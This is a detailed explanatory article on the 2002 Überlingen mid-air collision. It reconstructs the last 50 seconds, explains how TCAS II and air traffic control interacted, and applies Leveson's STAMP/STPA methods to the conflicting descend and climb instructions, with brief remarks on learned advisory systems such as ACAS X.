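# Conflicting instructions in the 2002 Überlingen collision: STAMP analyses and what they imply for learned advisory systems

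## Background: air traffic control, TCAS and the STAMP method

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft. An air traffic controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system had issued an instruction to climb. They descended, and so did the Boeing's crew, who were following their own system's instruction.

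Each crew followed instructions from one recognised source. The accident therefore raises the question of how the system as a whole can prevent conflicting instructions when a person on the ground and a machine on board can both direct the same aircraft. The official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), counted among the causes that aviation authorities had integrated airborne collision avoidance poorly with the rest of the system, under incomplete and partly contradictory rules.

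### How a controller keeps aircraft apart

Airliners cruise under instrument flight rules. Their crews fly a route and altitude that air traffic control has cleared, and a controller on the ground is responsible for keeping them clear of other traffic. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes air traffic control as the second of three layers of protection. The first is planning, which includes the convention that eastbound aircraft take odd-numbered levels and westbound aircraft even ones. The third is collision avoidance on board, which is most active in the last minute before a possible impact.

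Pilots and controllers give cruising heights as flight levels, in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure scale, so flight level 360 is nominally 36,000 feet. Both aircraft were cruising at that level on crossing routes. A controller can keep such a pair apart vertically or laterally, and needs only one of the two at any moment. The vertical minimum in European airspace above 29,000 feet was 1,000 feet, half the earlier figure (Ladkin, 2004, *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*). The lateral minimum on Zurich's radar was normally 5 nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.85 km). That night it was 7 because technicians were working on the system and the radar display was in a backup mode.

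The controller watches a radar picture, which at Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, and printed strips that show each flight's route, level and expected times. To resolve a conflict, the controller radios a crew with a new level or heading, which the crew reads back and flies. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs 40 seconds to lose 1,000 feet. Two aircraft approaching each other at 700 knots (nautical miles per hour) cover nearly 8 miles in that time. For them to reach the vertical minimum before they come within the 7-mile lateral minimum, the descent must start when they are almost 15 miles apart, about 76 seconds before their paths meet.

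Controllers sometimes overlook a conflict, so control centres also run a short-term conflict alert (STCA), a ground system that warns of an imminent loss of separation. Zurich's STCA gave a visual warning 120 seconds before the aircraft were due to pass within 6.5 miles and 750 feet of each other. It gave an audible warning only once they were less than 6.5 miles apart, a distance that takes 33 seconds to cover at 700 knots. Only the visual warning left a controller enough time to resolve a conflict in an orderly way, and the maintenance work had disabled it that night.

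### How TCAS II works

TCAS II is the airborne system that detects nearby aircraft by their transponders and tells the crew to climb or descend. Transponders are radio devices that answer radar signals with an identity and an altitude. The US Congress made the system compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, and European states required it on larger aircraft from 2000. TCAS II implements the international standard called ACAS. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried TCAS II version 7.0.

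TCAS II works without help from the ground. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's introduction to the system, a unit interrogates the transponders of surrounding aircraft, which reply. The delay before a reply gives the distance, the reply contains the altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. When another aircraft is near, the unit repeats this about once a second and uses successive replies to calculate how fast the two are closing and where they will be nearest. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

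The first alert is a traffic advisory. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but not manoeuvre yet. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows. The voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and an instrument marks the vertical speeds to fly in green and those to avoid in red. RAs are always vertical. The logic assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and settles into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute.

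TCAS II chooses an RA in two steps. It first projects both a climb and a descent and selects the direction that would produce the larger vertical gap at the closest point, unless that would send the aircraft through the other's altitude and the opposite direction would still give the required gap, 600 feet at these heights. It then picks the mildest manoeuvre in the chosen direction that achieves the required gap.

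Two aircraft that made this choice separately could both choose to climb. To prevent that, each unit tells the other once a second, for as long as the RA lasts, not to use the direction it has chosen. Usually one unit declares a threat slightly earlier and chooses freely, and the second takes the opposite direction. If both choose at the same instant and pick the same direction, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. One crew then hears "climb" and the other hears "descend", without the pilots having spoken to each other.

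TCAS II keeps monitoring the encounter after the first RA. If the aircraft are not separating as they should, it can strengthen the advisory ("increase descent, increase descent"), which calls for a vertical rate of 2,500 feet per minute and a pilot response within two and a half seconds. It can also reverse the RA's direction ("climb, climb NOW" or "descend, descend NOW"). Version 7.0 introduced reversals between two equipped aircraft, but its logic had a weakness that a later version addressed.

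According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it, though it also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. This protection depends on accurate altitude reports, a pilot who responds as the designers expected, and another aircraft that does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the resolution advisory (RA). When the Tupolev descended, its crew departed from the expected response, and its manoeuvre defeated the Boeing's RA.

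TCAS issues RAs without involving the controller. TCAS II equipment could transmit RAs to the ground, but the BFU reports that nobody had yet activated this link in 2002. A controller therefore learned of an RA only when a pilot had time to report it by radio.

### When the alerts come: tau

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger. Two aircraft 7 miles apart have half a minute left if they are flying at each other, and no problem at all if one is slowly catching up with the other. TCAS II therefore works mainly with time. The quantity is called tau:

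τ = range / closing speed

With the range in nautical miles and the speed in knots, the result is in hours, and multiplying by 3,600 turns it into seconds. Ladkin puts the closing speed at Überlingen at about 700 knots and gives the usual thresholds above 20,000 feet as 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for an RA. Turned round, the formula gives the distances at which the alerts are due:

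- traffic advisory: 700 × 48 / 3,600 ≈ 9.3 nautical miles
- RA: 700 × 35 / 3,600 ≈ 6.8 nautical miles

The recorded times fit this well, with 14 seconds between the two alerts where the thresholds predict 13.

The second distance lies just inside the 7-mile minimum that applied that night and just outside the 6.5 miles at which Zurich's audible warning sounded. So for two aircraft closing at this speed on the same level, the controller's last alarm and the crews' RAs arrive within seconds of each other. TCAS II becomes involved only if the controller has not resolved the conflict in good time, and a controller who acts late gives instructions in the same half-minute as TCAS II.

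The real logic modifies the formula, because simple tau fails when aircraft close slowly. If one overtakes another at 30 knots, a 35-second threshold lets it come within 0.3 miles before anything happens. TCAS II therefore also has a fixed range for such cases, at or before which it alerts however slow the approach. A separate test covers altitude: the two aircraft must be within a set vertical distance, or on course to reach the same altitude within the time threshold. That is why two airliners that cross in level flight 1,000 feet apart set off no alert. The FAA gives these values for heights between 20,000 and 42,000 feet:

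| | Traffic advisory | RA |
|---|---|---|
| Time threshold | 48 s | 35 s |
| Distance at a closing speed of 700 knots (calculated) | 9.3 NM | 6.8 NM |
| Fixed range for slow approaches | 1.3 NM | 1.1 NM |
| Fixed altitude difference | 850 ft | 700 ft |

### STAMP, STPA and CAST

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, simulated the Überlingen encounter for the inquiry. Its specialists found that TCAS II had issued its alerts as designed, and that the first RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart had both crews flown them accurately. Ladkin nevertheless argues that the system was a cause of the collision. Without an RA, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, which was at 34,890 feet when they collided, would have passed underneath. The RA and the crew's obedience to it were therefore necessary for the accident. On this argument, TCAS II was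 a cause of the collision without being defective, so searching for a defective part will not explain the accident.

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes) is an accident model made for such cases. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, begins by criticizing the usual models, which describe an accident as a chain of events, mostly component failures or human errors, in which each event makes the next one possible. She argues that the analyst's choices of where the chain begins and which conditions to include are largely subjective. Chains also have no good way to represent feedback, and they can miss accidents in which every part worked to its specification and the loss arose from their interaction. Leveson counts the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft among these accidents.

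In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. An invented example of a town's water supply illustrates the method's four main concepts. It is much simpler than the public water system of Ontario, which Leveson analysed.

- A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold to prevent a loss. Here, water that reaches the taps must not contain dangerous bacteria.
- The *control structure* is the map of who directs what. A plant operator sets the chlorine dose, a manager sets the operator's procedures, and a health authority sets standards for both.
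- *Feedback* is the information that comes back up this structure, such as chlorine readings and laboratory results.
- A *process model* is what a decision-maker takes the state of the process to be. The operator believes that the well is clean and that the usual dose is enough.

Suppose heavy rain washes manure into the well, and the laboratory sends its alarming result to the manager's office, where it waits over a weekend. The pump delivers the dose the operator set, the operator follows the procedure, and the laboratory's measurement is correct. People still fall ill, because the result did not reach the operator in time to change their process model. A chain-of-events analysis would probably end at the operator, who failed to raise the dose. A STAMP analyst would ask why the result went to the office and not to the plant.

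The operator's failure to raise the dose is an *unsafe control action*, meaning one that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or ended too soon. If the manager could also change the dose from a computer at head office, there would be an *overlap*, with two decision-makers acting on the same process. Each might leave the problem to the other, or one might undo the other's change. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) treats coordination among several decision-makers as a separate category in her classification of accident causes, and Überlingen belongs in that category.

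In the STAMP literature, a "controller" is anything that issues control actions, whether a pilot, a computer, a manager or a ministry, while in writing on air traffic it is the person at the radar screen. Analyses of Überlingen use both senses, sometimes close together. Here "controller" always means the human air traffic controller, and "decision-maker" is used for the broader STAMP sense.

Two methods apply the STAMP model. The first, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is a hazard analysis done before an accident. The analyst draws the control structure, identifies the control actions that could be hazardous, and works out how each might come about. Leveson applied STPA to TCAS II in 2004 and judged the result more complete than an existing conventional analysis, though she was assessing a method she had invented.

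Analysts use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) after a loss. They begin with the events closest to the accident, identify the hazard and the control structure that should have contained it, and examine the physical process before moving up through the higher levels of the structure. They also examine coordination between decision-makers and gradual drift towards higher risk, each separately, before making recommendations. Leveson warns about hindsight bias, the tendency to judge people by an outcome they could not have foreseen.

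### Learned advisory systems

People wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. Katz and colleagues describe its logic as a large collection of if-then statements applied to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. Engineers can read these rules, but changing one can shift the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, instead described encounters in terms of probabilities, specified how to balance safety against needless alerts, and used an optimisation procedure to compute the policy. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, uses the same set of vertical RAs as TCAS II. European Union rules (2025) accept either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1 on larger turbine aeroplanes, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists no other collision-avoidance system as mandated in Europe.

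A learned advisory system is a tool whose recommendations come from a model trained on data or by trial in simulation, not from hand-written rules. ACAS X is a borderline case because engineers specified its model of encounters but did not write its individual decisions. A clearer example is a program trained on records of how controllers resolved past conflicts, which then suggests a heading or a level to the controller on duty. Because such a program advises the controller and not the crew, any disagreement between its recommendation and the controller's judgement arises on the ground, before anyone has spoken to the crew.

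## Establish who was told what, and when

To explain why two instructions conflicted, an analyst first needs to know when each one reached each person and who else could hear it. At Überlingen, most of that information comes from the last 50 seconds before the collision.

### Put the recordings on one clock

The BFU worked from the voice and data recorders of both aircraft, Zurich's radio recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit. Impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's unit, but each unit stores data about the other aircraft, so the Tupolev's memory also held the Boeing's altitudes and the direction of its RA.

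Comparing these sources requires a common timeline. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, investigators built one from each aircraft's first radio contact with Zurich. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

The sources also differ in precision. The Boeing's flight data recorder stored altitude to the foot, while the Tupolev's resolved it only to about 200 feet. The TCAS data come every two seconds, with altitudes in 128-foot steps. An analyst should therefore treat two events a second apart as simultaneous, unless a sound recording shows which came first.

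The record is least complete for the controller. Zurich's system did not store the picture that its backup radar mode produced. No microphone recorded speech and noise at the workstation either, and the BFU later recommended such recording. Investigators depended largely on four interviews to establish what the controller saw and noticed.

Chris Johnson, who reviewed the investigation for EUROCONTROL, found a similar gap in the BFU's summary timeline, which covers events in the two cockpits but has no column for the controller (*Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, 2004). Johnson added one and marked each event with the page of the BFU report that supports it. The BFU did include the control room in a second-by-second chart of the last minute, in the set of appendices that opens with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

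The controller and both crews shared one radio frequency, so the Boeing's commander could hear the controller's calls to the Tupolev. The Boeing made no call between 21:30:11, when the Tupolev joined the frequency, and 21:35:19, so the Tupolev's crew heard nothing from it in that time. Each crew heard its own TCAS unit but not the other aircraft's, and the controller heard neither.

### The last 50 seconds

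In the Tupolev, the instructor, who was also the pilot in command, sat on the right and handled the radio. The pilot under supervision was flying from the left seat, and a copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. In the Boeing, the copilot had just left for the lavatory, so the commander was alone at the controls. The controller was also handling a late Airbus on a second frequency, from the next workstation.

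The distances in the last column come from the BFU's TCAS data, interpolated where an event falls between two readings.

| Time (seconds to collision) | Controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | TCAS units and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 (50) | | Instructor and copilot call out the alert | Copilot is away from the seat | Traffic advisory in both aircraft; 9.9 NM |
| 21:34:49 (43) | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to level 350 and to expedite, because of crossing traffic | Hears the instruction | Commander can hear the call | 8.5 NM |
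| 21:34:54 (38) | Still speaking | Instructor orders the descent | | 7.5 NM |
| 21:34:56 (36) | Finishes the instruction | Pilot pushes the control column forward; nobody reads the instruction back | | RAs: "climb" in the Tupolev, "descend" in the Boeing; 7.1 NM |
| 21:34:58–59 (34–33) | | Copilot points out the "climb" call; instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | Commander switches off the autopilot and begins to descend | 6.6 NM |
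| 21:35:00 (32) | Audible STCA sounds; nobody in the room hears it | | | 6.3 NM |
| 21:35:03 (29) | Repeats the instruction to descend | Instructor acknowledges at once | | 5.7 NM |
| 21:35:10 (22) | | | Copilot is back in the seat; crew steepens the descent | "Increase descent" in the Boeing; 4.3 NM |
| 21:35:13 (19) | Reports traffic at "2 o'clock", level 360 | Instructor searches ahead and to the right | | 3.7 NM |
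| 21:35:19 (13) | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear the Boeing | | Reports a "TCAS descent" | 2.5 NM |
| 21:35:24 (8) | Radar picture first clearly shows the Boeing descending | Copilot points out the "climb" call again | | "Increase climb" in the Tupolev; 1.5 NM |
| 21:35:32 (0) | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev received the "climb" resolution advisory (RA) because it was flying about 50 feet higher than the Boeing. TCAS units do not coordinate strengthened RAs, so the two aircraft received theirs 14 seconds apart. TCAS could reverse the RAs only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, but these two descended almost together.

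Pilots and controllers give directions as positions on a clock face, with twelve o'clock straight ahead. The controller said the Boeing was ahead and to the right, but it was ahead and to the left, at ten o'clock. The flight level the controller gave was also out of date, because the Boeing had already descended to about level 356.

### Work out the intervals

The gaps between these events show what each person could have known in time:

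- traffic advisories to first instruction: 7 seconds
- start of first instruction to RAs: 7 seconds
- RAs to repeated instruction: 7 seconds
- RAs to the Boeing's radio report: 23 seconds
- RAs to a clear sign on the radar: 28 seconds
- RAs to collision: 36 seconds

The controller was already late when this sequence began. According to the BFU, the controller had to give the instruction by 21:33:49 to preserve separation at a normal rate of descent, but gave it exactly a minute later.

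The 23 seconds before the Boeing crew's report are the most important interval for the conflict between the two instructions. During that time, the controller could not hear or see anything that showed TCAS had intervened, and the distance between the aircraft shrank from 7.1 to about 2.5 miles.

The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its RA. The frequency was free for the first seven seconds, but the commander was flying the manoeuvre alone. Radio calls then occupied the frequency while the controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev, its crew acknowledged it and the controller added the traffic information. The BFU considers 23 seconds too long in general, but accepts that the Boeing's crew called as soon as the frequency was free again. The controller's calls therefore helped to delay a report that would have shown that the instruction conflicted with an RA.

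About 11 seconds after the RAs, the Tupolev's instructor acknowledged the controller's repeated instruction to descend. He could have reported the "climb" RA in that reply, but he only confirmed the descent.

Radar would have shown the controller the descent even later. When the picture refreshed at 21:35:12, it showed the Boeing at level 359, within normal tolerance of its assigned level. The next refresh came at 21:35:24. That is a more convincing time for when the controller could first have recognised the descent, although the BFU report elsewhere gives 21:35:12.

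The BFU thought it unlikely that the controller could have averted the collision even if he had heard the Boeing's report. His first instruction to the Tupolev had taken almost eight seconds to say. A call of the same length, begun when the Boeing's crew started speaking, would have left the Tupolev's crew five seconds to react and change course. To avoid repeating the instruction, the controller would have had to learn of the RAs within seven seconds of their being issued.

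### Settle which came first

Secondary accounts disagree about the order of the controller's first instruction, the Tupolev's descent and the RA. Recorded data show that the Tupolev was already descending at more than 1,100 feet per minute 25 seconds before the collision. The web page *Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev TU-154M plane crash* is therefore wrong to put the start of the descent at about that time, 11 seconds after the RA. That timing would mean the crew was still in level flight when TCAS told them to climb, and only later chose to descend.

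The BFU's documents give three times for the start of the descent: 21:34:54 in the appendices, 21:34:56 in the history of the flight and 21:34:57 in the chapter on TCAS. These times are consistent if they refer respectively to the instructor's order, the movement of the control column and the aircraft's first response.

The controller began the first instruction seven seconds before the RA, which sounded during the last second of that instruction. The instructor had ordered the descent about two seconds before the RA. Accounts that place the controller's instruction after the RA are correct only about the repeated instruction.

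When the RA sounded, the crew had just accepted an instruction to descend and begun to carry it out, so following the RA meant reversing that decision. A climb was still physically easy because the aircraft had barely begun to descend. According to the TCAS data, it was descending at 155 feet per minute when the RA sounded and at 451 feet per minute four seconds later. TCAS II allows five seconds for a response. Two seconds after that period ended, the controller told the crew again to descend.

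The sequence also helps to test arguments about blame. In a dissenting statement reproduced in the BFU's appendices, Russia argued that the crew could not follow the RA because they were by then at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. The traffic information came 17 seconds after the RA, and the Tupolev reached 35,500 feet about 20 seconds after it. Both came too late to explain why the crew did not climb at first, though they may have made it harder for the crew to change their minds later.

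An early press report caused similar confusion about when the wrong bearing was given. Flight International reported that it was given 30 seconds before the collision, which would make it part of the repeated instruction, while the crew was still discussing the RA. The BFU's final report puts it at 19 or 20 seconds before the collision, after the crew had acknowledged that instruction. The wrong bearing misdirected the instructor's search for the Boeing, but it came too late to affect the original choice to descend.

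### The causes the BFU named

The BFU listed two immediate causes:

- Air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and told the Tupolev to descend when it could no longer ensure the prescribed separation.
- The Tupolev's crew followed that instruction and continued to descend against the RA.

It added three systemic causes:

- Aviation authorities had integrated airborne collision avoidance poorly, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules and manuals.
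- The management of the Swiss air navigation company did not ensure that controllers staffed all open workstations throughout the night.
- The same management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times while the other rested.

Russia, Bahrain and Switzerland, all parties to the inquiry, thought the list incomplete or badly weighted. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, complained that some findings could be read as blaming individuals for conditions that others had created. Switzerland wanted to add a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 350 (35,000 feet). The Tupolev did descend through that level, but too late for it to matter much. At the recorded rate of descent, about 1,900 feet per minute, it passed 35,000 feet three to four seconds before the collision and was only 110 feet lower when it struck the Boeing.

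Johnson compared the listed causes with the BFU's 19 recommendations and found that two of the recommendations addressed safety problems that no listed cause covered. One concerned maintenance planning and the other backup telephones. Both problems affected the controller that night, so an analyst who started only from the listed causes would miss them.

### What the timeline leaves open

Even a complete table records what people did without explaining it. Johnson gives the example of the Boeing's request to climb to level 360, which the controller approved at 21:26:36. A timeline shows the request and the approval, but not that the climb would put the Boeing on a collision course with the Tupolev, or why the controller saw no reason to refuse.

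It is also unclear what alerted the controller to the conflict. His first instruction came seven seconds after the traffic advisories. Johnson thought this was too close to be a coincidence and suggested that the controller had overheard something on the radio. The transcript does not support this, since neither crew transmitted anything about the advisories. The controller had been talking to the Airbus shortly before and may have just looked back at the other traffic.

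Choosing where to start the timeline is a further difficulty, which Leveson raises about event chains in general. The BFU's summary timeline begins at 21:21:50, with the Boeing's first call to Zurich. Johnson moved the start back to 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, but found this was still too late to include the planning of the maintenance work.

The table shows that the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the "climb" call and that the instructor answered by referring to the controller, but not why that answer seemed sufficient to an experienced pilot. To explain that, an analyst has to examine the crew's manuals, their training, and what they could see from the cockpit.

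## Draw the control structure and list the unsafe control actions

A STAMP control structure shows who could direct the Tupolev and what information each of them received. An analyst needs to know this first to understand why the instructor deferred to the controller. Leveson drew a control structure for TCAS II in her 2004 working paper, as the first worked example of STPA.

She named the hazards, restated them as safety constraints, and drew the control structure before identifying the unsafe control actions and their causes. Her drawing covers the aircraft, the crews, the TCAS units and the controller. It omits managers and regulators because the older analysis she wanted to test her results against also omitted them. The same steps work for Überlingen, where the analyst can also check the list of unsafe control actions against what people did.

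### Name the hazards and constraints

Leveson listed six hazards that TCAS II could cause or contribute to:

- a near mid-air collision
- a controlled manoeuvre into the ground
- a pilot's loss of control of the aircraft
- interference with other safety-related systems on board
- interference with the ground system, such as its radar or radio
- interference with a safety-related instruction from a controller, for example to avoid bad weather or restricted airspace

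The last of these concerns instructions given for reasons other than traffic. Although it looks closest to Überlingen, a conflict over how to keep two aircraft apart belongs under the near mid-air collision, which she defined as two controlled aircraft violating the minimum separation. This is the only hazard she went on to analyse.

This definition of the hazard is broad. When the resolution advisories (RAs) sounded, the two aircraft were 7.1 miles apart at almost the same height, and the minimum lateral separation was 7 miles. Closing at 700 knots, they fell below that minimum about half a second later. By the time the two sources of instruction conflicted, it was too late to prevent the hazard, but still possible to prevent the collision.

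Each hazard becomes a constraint. In her 2011 book, Leveson lists the constraints on air traffic control alongside those on TCAS. Controllers must give instructions that keep aircraft safely apart. TCAS must give effective guidance in time, and must not contribute to a near mid-air collision that would not otherwise have happened. Both must therefore keep the same aircraft apart, and she points to this shared duty as a source of conflict.

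Another of her constraints requires TCAS to depart as little as possible from the controller's clearances. The Tupolev's RA was opposite to the crew's clearance, because the controller had changed that clearance from level 360 to level 350 seven seconds earlier.

### Draw who directs whom

For one aircraft, the structure consists of these links:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Crew | Instructions and traffic information, by radio |
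| TCAS II | Crew | Traffic advisories and RAs, by voice and display |
| Crew | Aircraft | Control movements |
| TCAS II | The other aircraft's TCAS II | The vertical direction not to use |
| Own altimeter and other aircraft's transponders | TCAS II | Heights, distances and rough bearings |
| Aircraft, through radar | Controller | Position and level, every 12 seconds at Zurich |
| Crew | Controller | Readbacks and reports, by radio |
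| TCAS II | Controller | Nothing |
| Controller | TCAS II | Nothing |

The crew receives instructions from both the controller and TCAS, which have no direct link to each other. Leveson identifies the missing feedback path from the RA to the controller as the weak point of the structure. In her later book, she explains that the designers saw no practical way at the time to send RAs to the ground automatically, so they relied on a procedure. The pilot was to follow the RA at once while the copilot reported it by radio.

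This procedure requires a second pilot in the seat, a free frequency and a controller who is listening to it. The Boeing's crew lacked each of these at some point. The Tupolev's crew never reported its RA, although it had more than enough people to do so.

The control structure also has no path from the controller to TCAS. The inputs Leveson lists for TCAS II describe its own aircraft, nearby aircraft, and the pilot's displays and controls, but not the controller's instructions. The Tupolev's unit therefore selected "climb" with no input showing that the controller had just told the crew to descend.

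Leveson later added the levels above the cockpit and the control room. Each airline writes procedures for responding to RAs, trains its pilots and checks their performance. Management on the ground does the same for controllers, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets worldwide policy for both. She counts three influences on how a pilot responds to an RA: TCAS, the controller and the airline. The airline's instructions reach the pilot long before the flight, through manuals and training.

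Some descriptions of TCAS leave out the controller because the system is meant to work as an independent backup. Ladkin objects that the controller's words changed what the Tupolev's crew had reason to do. He thinks analysts should examine any input that can affect a crew's decision, whether or not its source formally counts as part of the collision-avoidance system.

### List what each decision-maker needs to know

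A decision-maker can control a process only if it has an adequate model of that process. Leveson divides this model into initial values, a current state and a rule for updating that state, and an analyst should check all three.

She gives an example of a wrong initial value. TCAS II issues no RAs below 500 feet above the ground, to avoid disturbing landings. If a pilot restarts the unit in flight and its altitude begins at zero, it will issue no RAs until it receives an altimeter reading. The pilot may think the unit is fully working, and no component has failed. She recommends setting every such value to "unknown" at startup.

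For the people in the structure, she lists these contents:

- The crew needs to know the state of its own aircraft, which other aircraft are threats, whether TCAS is working and what it currently advises.
- The controller needs to know where the aircraft are, where they are going and which of them will conflict.

The second list depends on the first because once a crew begins to follow an RA, the controller's prediction of that aircraft's path is wrong, however good the radar. Ladkin adds that the controller and the two crews understood the situation in three contradictory ways, which is relevant to why each acted as they did.

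### Distinguish an overlap from a boundary

Leveson borrows the terms "overlap" and "boundary area" from the French work psychologist Jacques Leplat, who thought accidents were most likely where decision-makers' areas of control meet. Decision-makers in an overlap act on the same process, while those in a boundary area control separate processes, and it is unclear who is responsible for the point where those processes meet.

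One of Leplat's examples of a boundary comes from an iron and steel plant. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. The furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it, so nobody did.

An Airbus A320 accident at Bangalore involved such an overlap. The pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed that the copilot would switch off his own, but the copilot did not. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a different descent mode than the pilot expected, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

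Leplat also cited a steel industry study in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, though such areas were a small part of the whole. The figure is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, since work that needs several groups may be more dangerous to begin with.

Control overlapped at Überlingen because the controller and TCAS both gave instructions about the vertical path of the same aircraft within the same half-minute. If the problem had been an unclear boundary, we would expect a missing action, such as a controller staying silent because they expected TCAS to deal with the conflict.

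The planned arrangement did divide responsibility between the controller and TCAS, by time. Ladkin describes TCAS as a last resort, after which the controller is supposed to play no part. Under the procedures he cites, controllers are not responsible for separating aircraft that are responding to an RA until the crews report that they are clear of the conflict. This handover works only if the controller learns of it. At Überlingen the controller did not learn of it in time and continued to act.

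The two TCAS units also overlap, because each selects a manoeuvre that affects the gap between the same two aircraft. They coordinate their choices automatically, but the controller had no automatic link with TCAS.

Leveson treats the collision as a failure of coordination and draws on a STAMP analysis by Wong, who mapped the communication links around the Zurich controller as planned and as they were that night. Many of the planned links were only partial, because only one party at a time can speak on a radio frequency. Most of the losses that night originated in the control centre, and the only complete loop left was between the two TCAS units, which can advise crews but cannot move an aircraft.

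This account lists the link between the Tupolev's crew and its TCAS unit as broken because the crew ignored the RA. That classification is doubtful, because the copilot pointed out the "climb" call twice. The crew received the message but acted on another one. An analyst who records a broken link will look for a clearer alarm, but the crew's difficulty was choosing between two instructions it had heard.

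### Apply the four types of unsafe control action

For TCAS II and the near mid-air collision, Leveson turns the four types (missing, unsafe, mistimed, ended too soon) into a short list:

- The aircraft are on a near-collision course, and TCAS issues no RA that avoids it.
- The aircraft are close, and TCAS issues an RA that reduces their vertical separation.
- TCAS issues the RA too late.
- TCAS removes the RA too soon.

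Each item on the list becomes a constraint when it is reversed. For example, TCAS must not remove an RA before the aircraft have resolved the conflict. Her list for pilots has five items because she separates actions that fail to avoid a near collision from actions that create one.

Leveson widened the four types in 2011. An action can now also be one that nobody follows, one that comes too early or in the wrong order, or one that goes on too long. The last addition matters for Überlingen, as the bottom row of this table shows:

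| Type | Controller | TCAS II units | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not cancel the descent after the RAs | Issue no reversal | Does not climb after the "climb" RA | |
| Unsafe | Repeats the instruction to descend 7 seconds after the RAs | Tell the Boeing to increase its descent while the Tupolev is also descending | Descends against the RA | Descends with the Tupolev, as its own RA requires |
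| Mistimed | Gives the first instruction a minute after the latest time for an orderly descent | | | |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | | Keep the "descend" RA in force until the collision | Continues to descend after the "increase climb" RA | Continues to descend until the collision |

Whether a control action is unsafe depends on what the other decision-makers are doing at the time, so an entry in the table does not imply fault. The Boeing's crew appears twice even though it flew the manoeuvre that TCAS required. The Boeing's descent was safe as long as the Tupolev climbed or stayed level, and became unsafe because the Tupolev descended.

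Some events fit more than one cell, so the number of entries in a column means little. For example, the missing reversal and the "descend" RA that stayed in force are the same event described in two ways.

The table also omits the Boeing's late radio report, the Tupolev's missing report and the wrong bearing the controller gave. These were failures of information, which analysts examine in the last step of STPA. For each unsafe action, they trace the control loop and check the decision rule, the process model, coordination with others, the execution of the action and the feedback.

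Designers added reversals to TCAS late in its development, for cases in which the other aircraft does not follow its RA. Ladkin finds it hard to imagine a clearer case for a reversal than two aircraft that keep matching each other's height while closing at 700 knots, yet the conditions for one were not met at Überlingen. He concludes that the equipment worked as specified but that the specification did not match its purpose, which in STAMP terms is a flaw in the decision rule.

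The designers had reason to be cautious about reversals, because when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, a reversal can send one into the other. Leveson, who helped to specify TCAS II, records a constraint that reversals must be "extremely rare", but found no definition of that phrase in the documents. TCAS also must not reverse an RA in the last ten seconds if less than 200 feet separates the aircraft vertically. At Überlingen, that left about 26 seconds after the RAs in which a reversal was possible, and the first five were allowed for the pilots to react.

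### Work through the combinations

The table lists each decision-maker's unsafe control actions separately. To see how these actions combined, an analyst can write out each crew's options after the RAs. The Tupolev could climb, as TCAS required, or descend, as the controller had instructed. The Boeing could descend, as TCAS required, or stay at level 360, where the controller had left it.

The vertical gaps can be estimated from the standard response. The paths crossed 36 seconds after the RAs. If a pilot reacts within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, 31 seconds remain for the manoeuvre:

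1,500 × 31 / 60 = 775 feet

This slightly overstates the result, because an aircraft needs a few seconds to reach that rate.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Whom the crews follow | Approximate gap when the paths cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | Both follow TCAS | 1,550 ft |
| Climbs | Stays level | Tupolev follows TCAS, Boeing follows the controller | 775 ft |
| Descends | Stays level | Both follow the controller | 600 ft or more |
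| Descends | Descends | Tupolev follows the controller, Boeing follows TCAS | None: the aircraft collide |

Ladkin's estimate of 600 feet of clearance, had the Boeing stayed level, is cautious. According to the BFU, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 1,110 feet below flight level 360. If the Tupolev had levelled off at flight level 350 as instructed, the gap would have been 1,000 feet.

Leveson writes that the crews would have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The table supports this, since only one of the four combinations ends in a collision, and in that one, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

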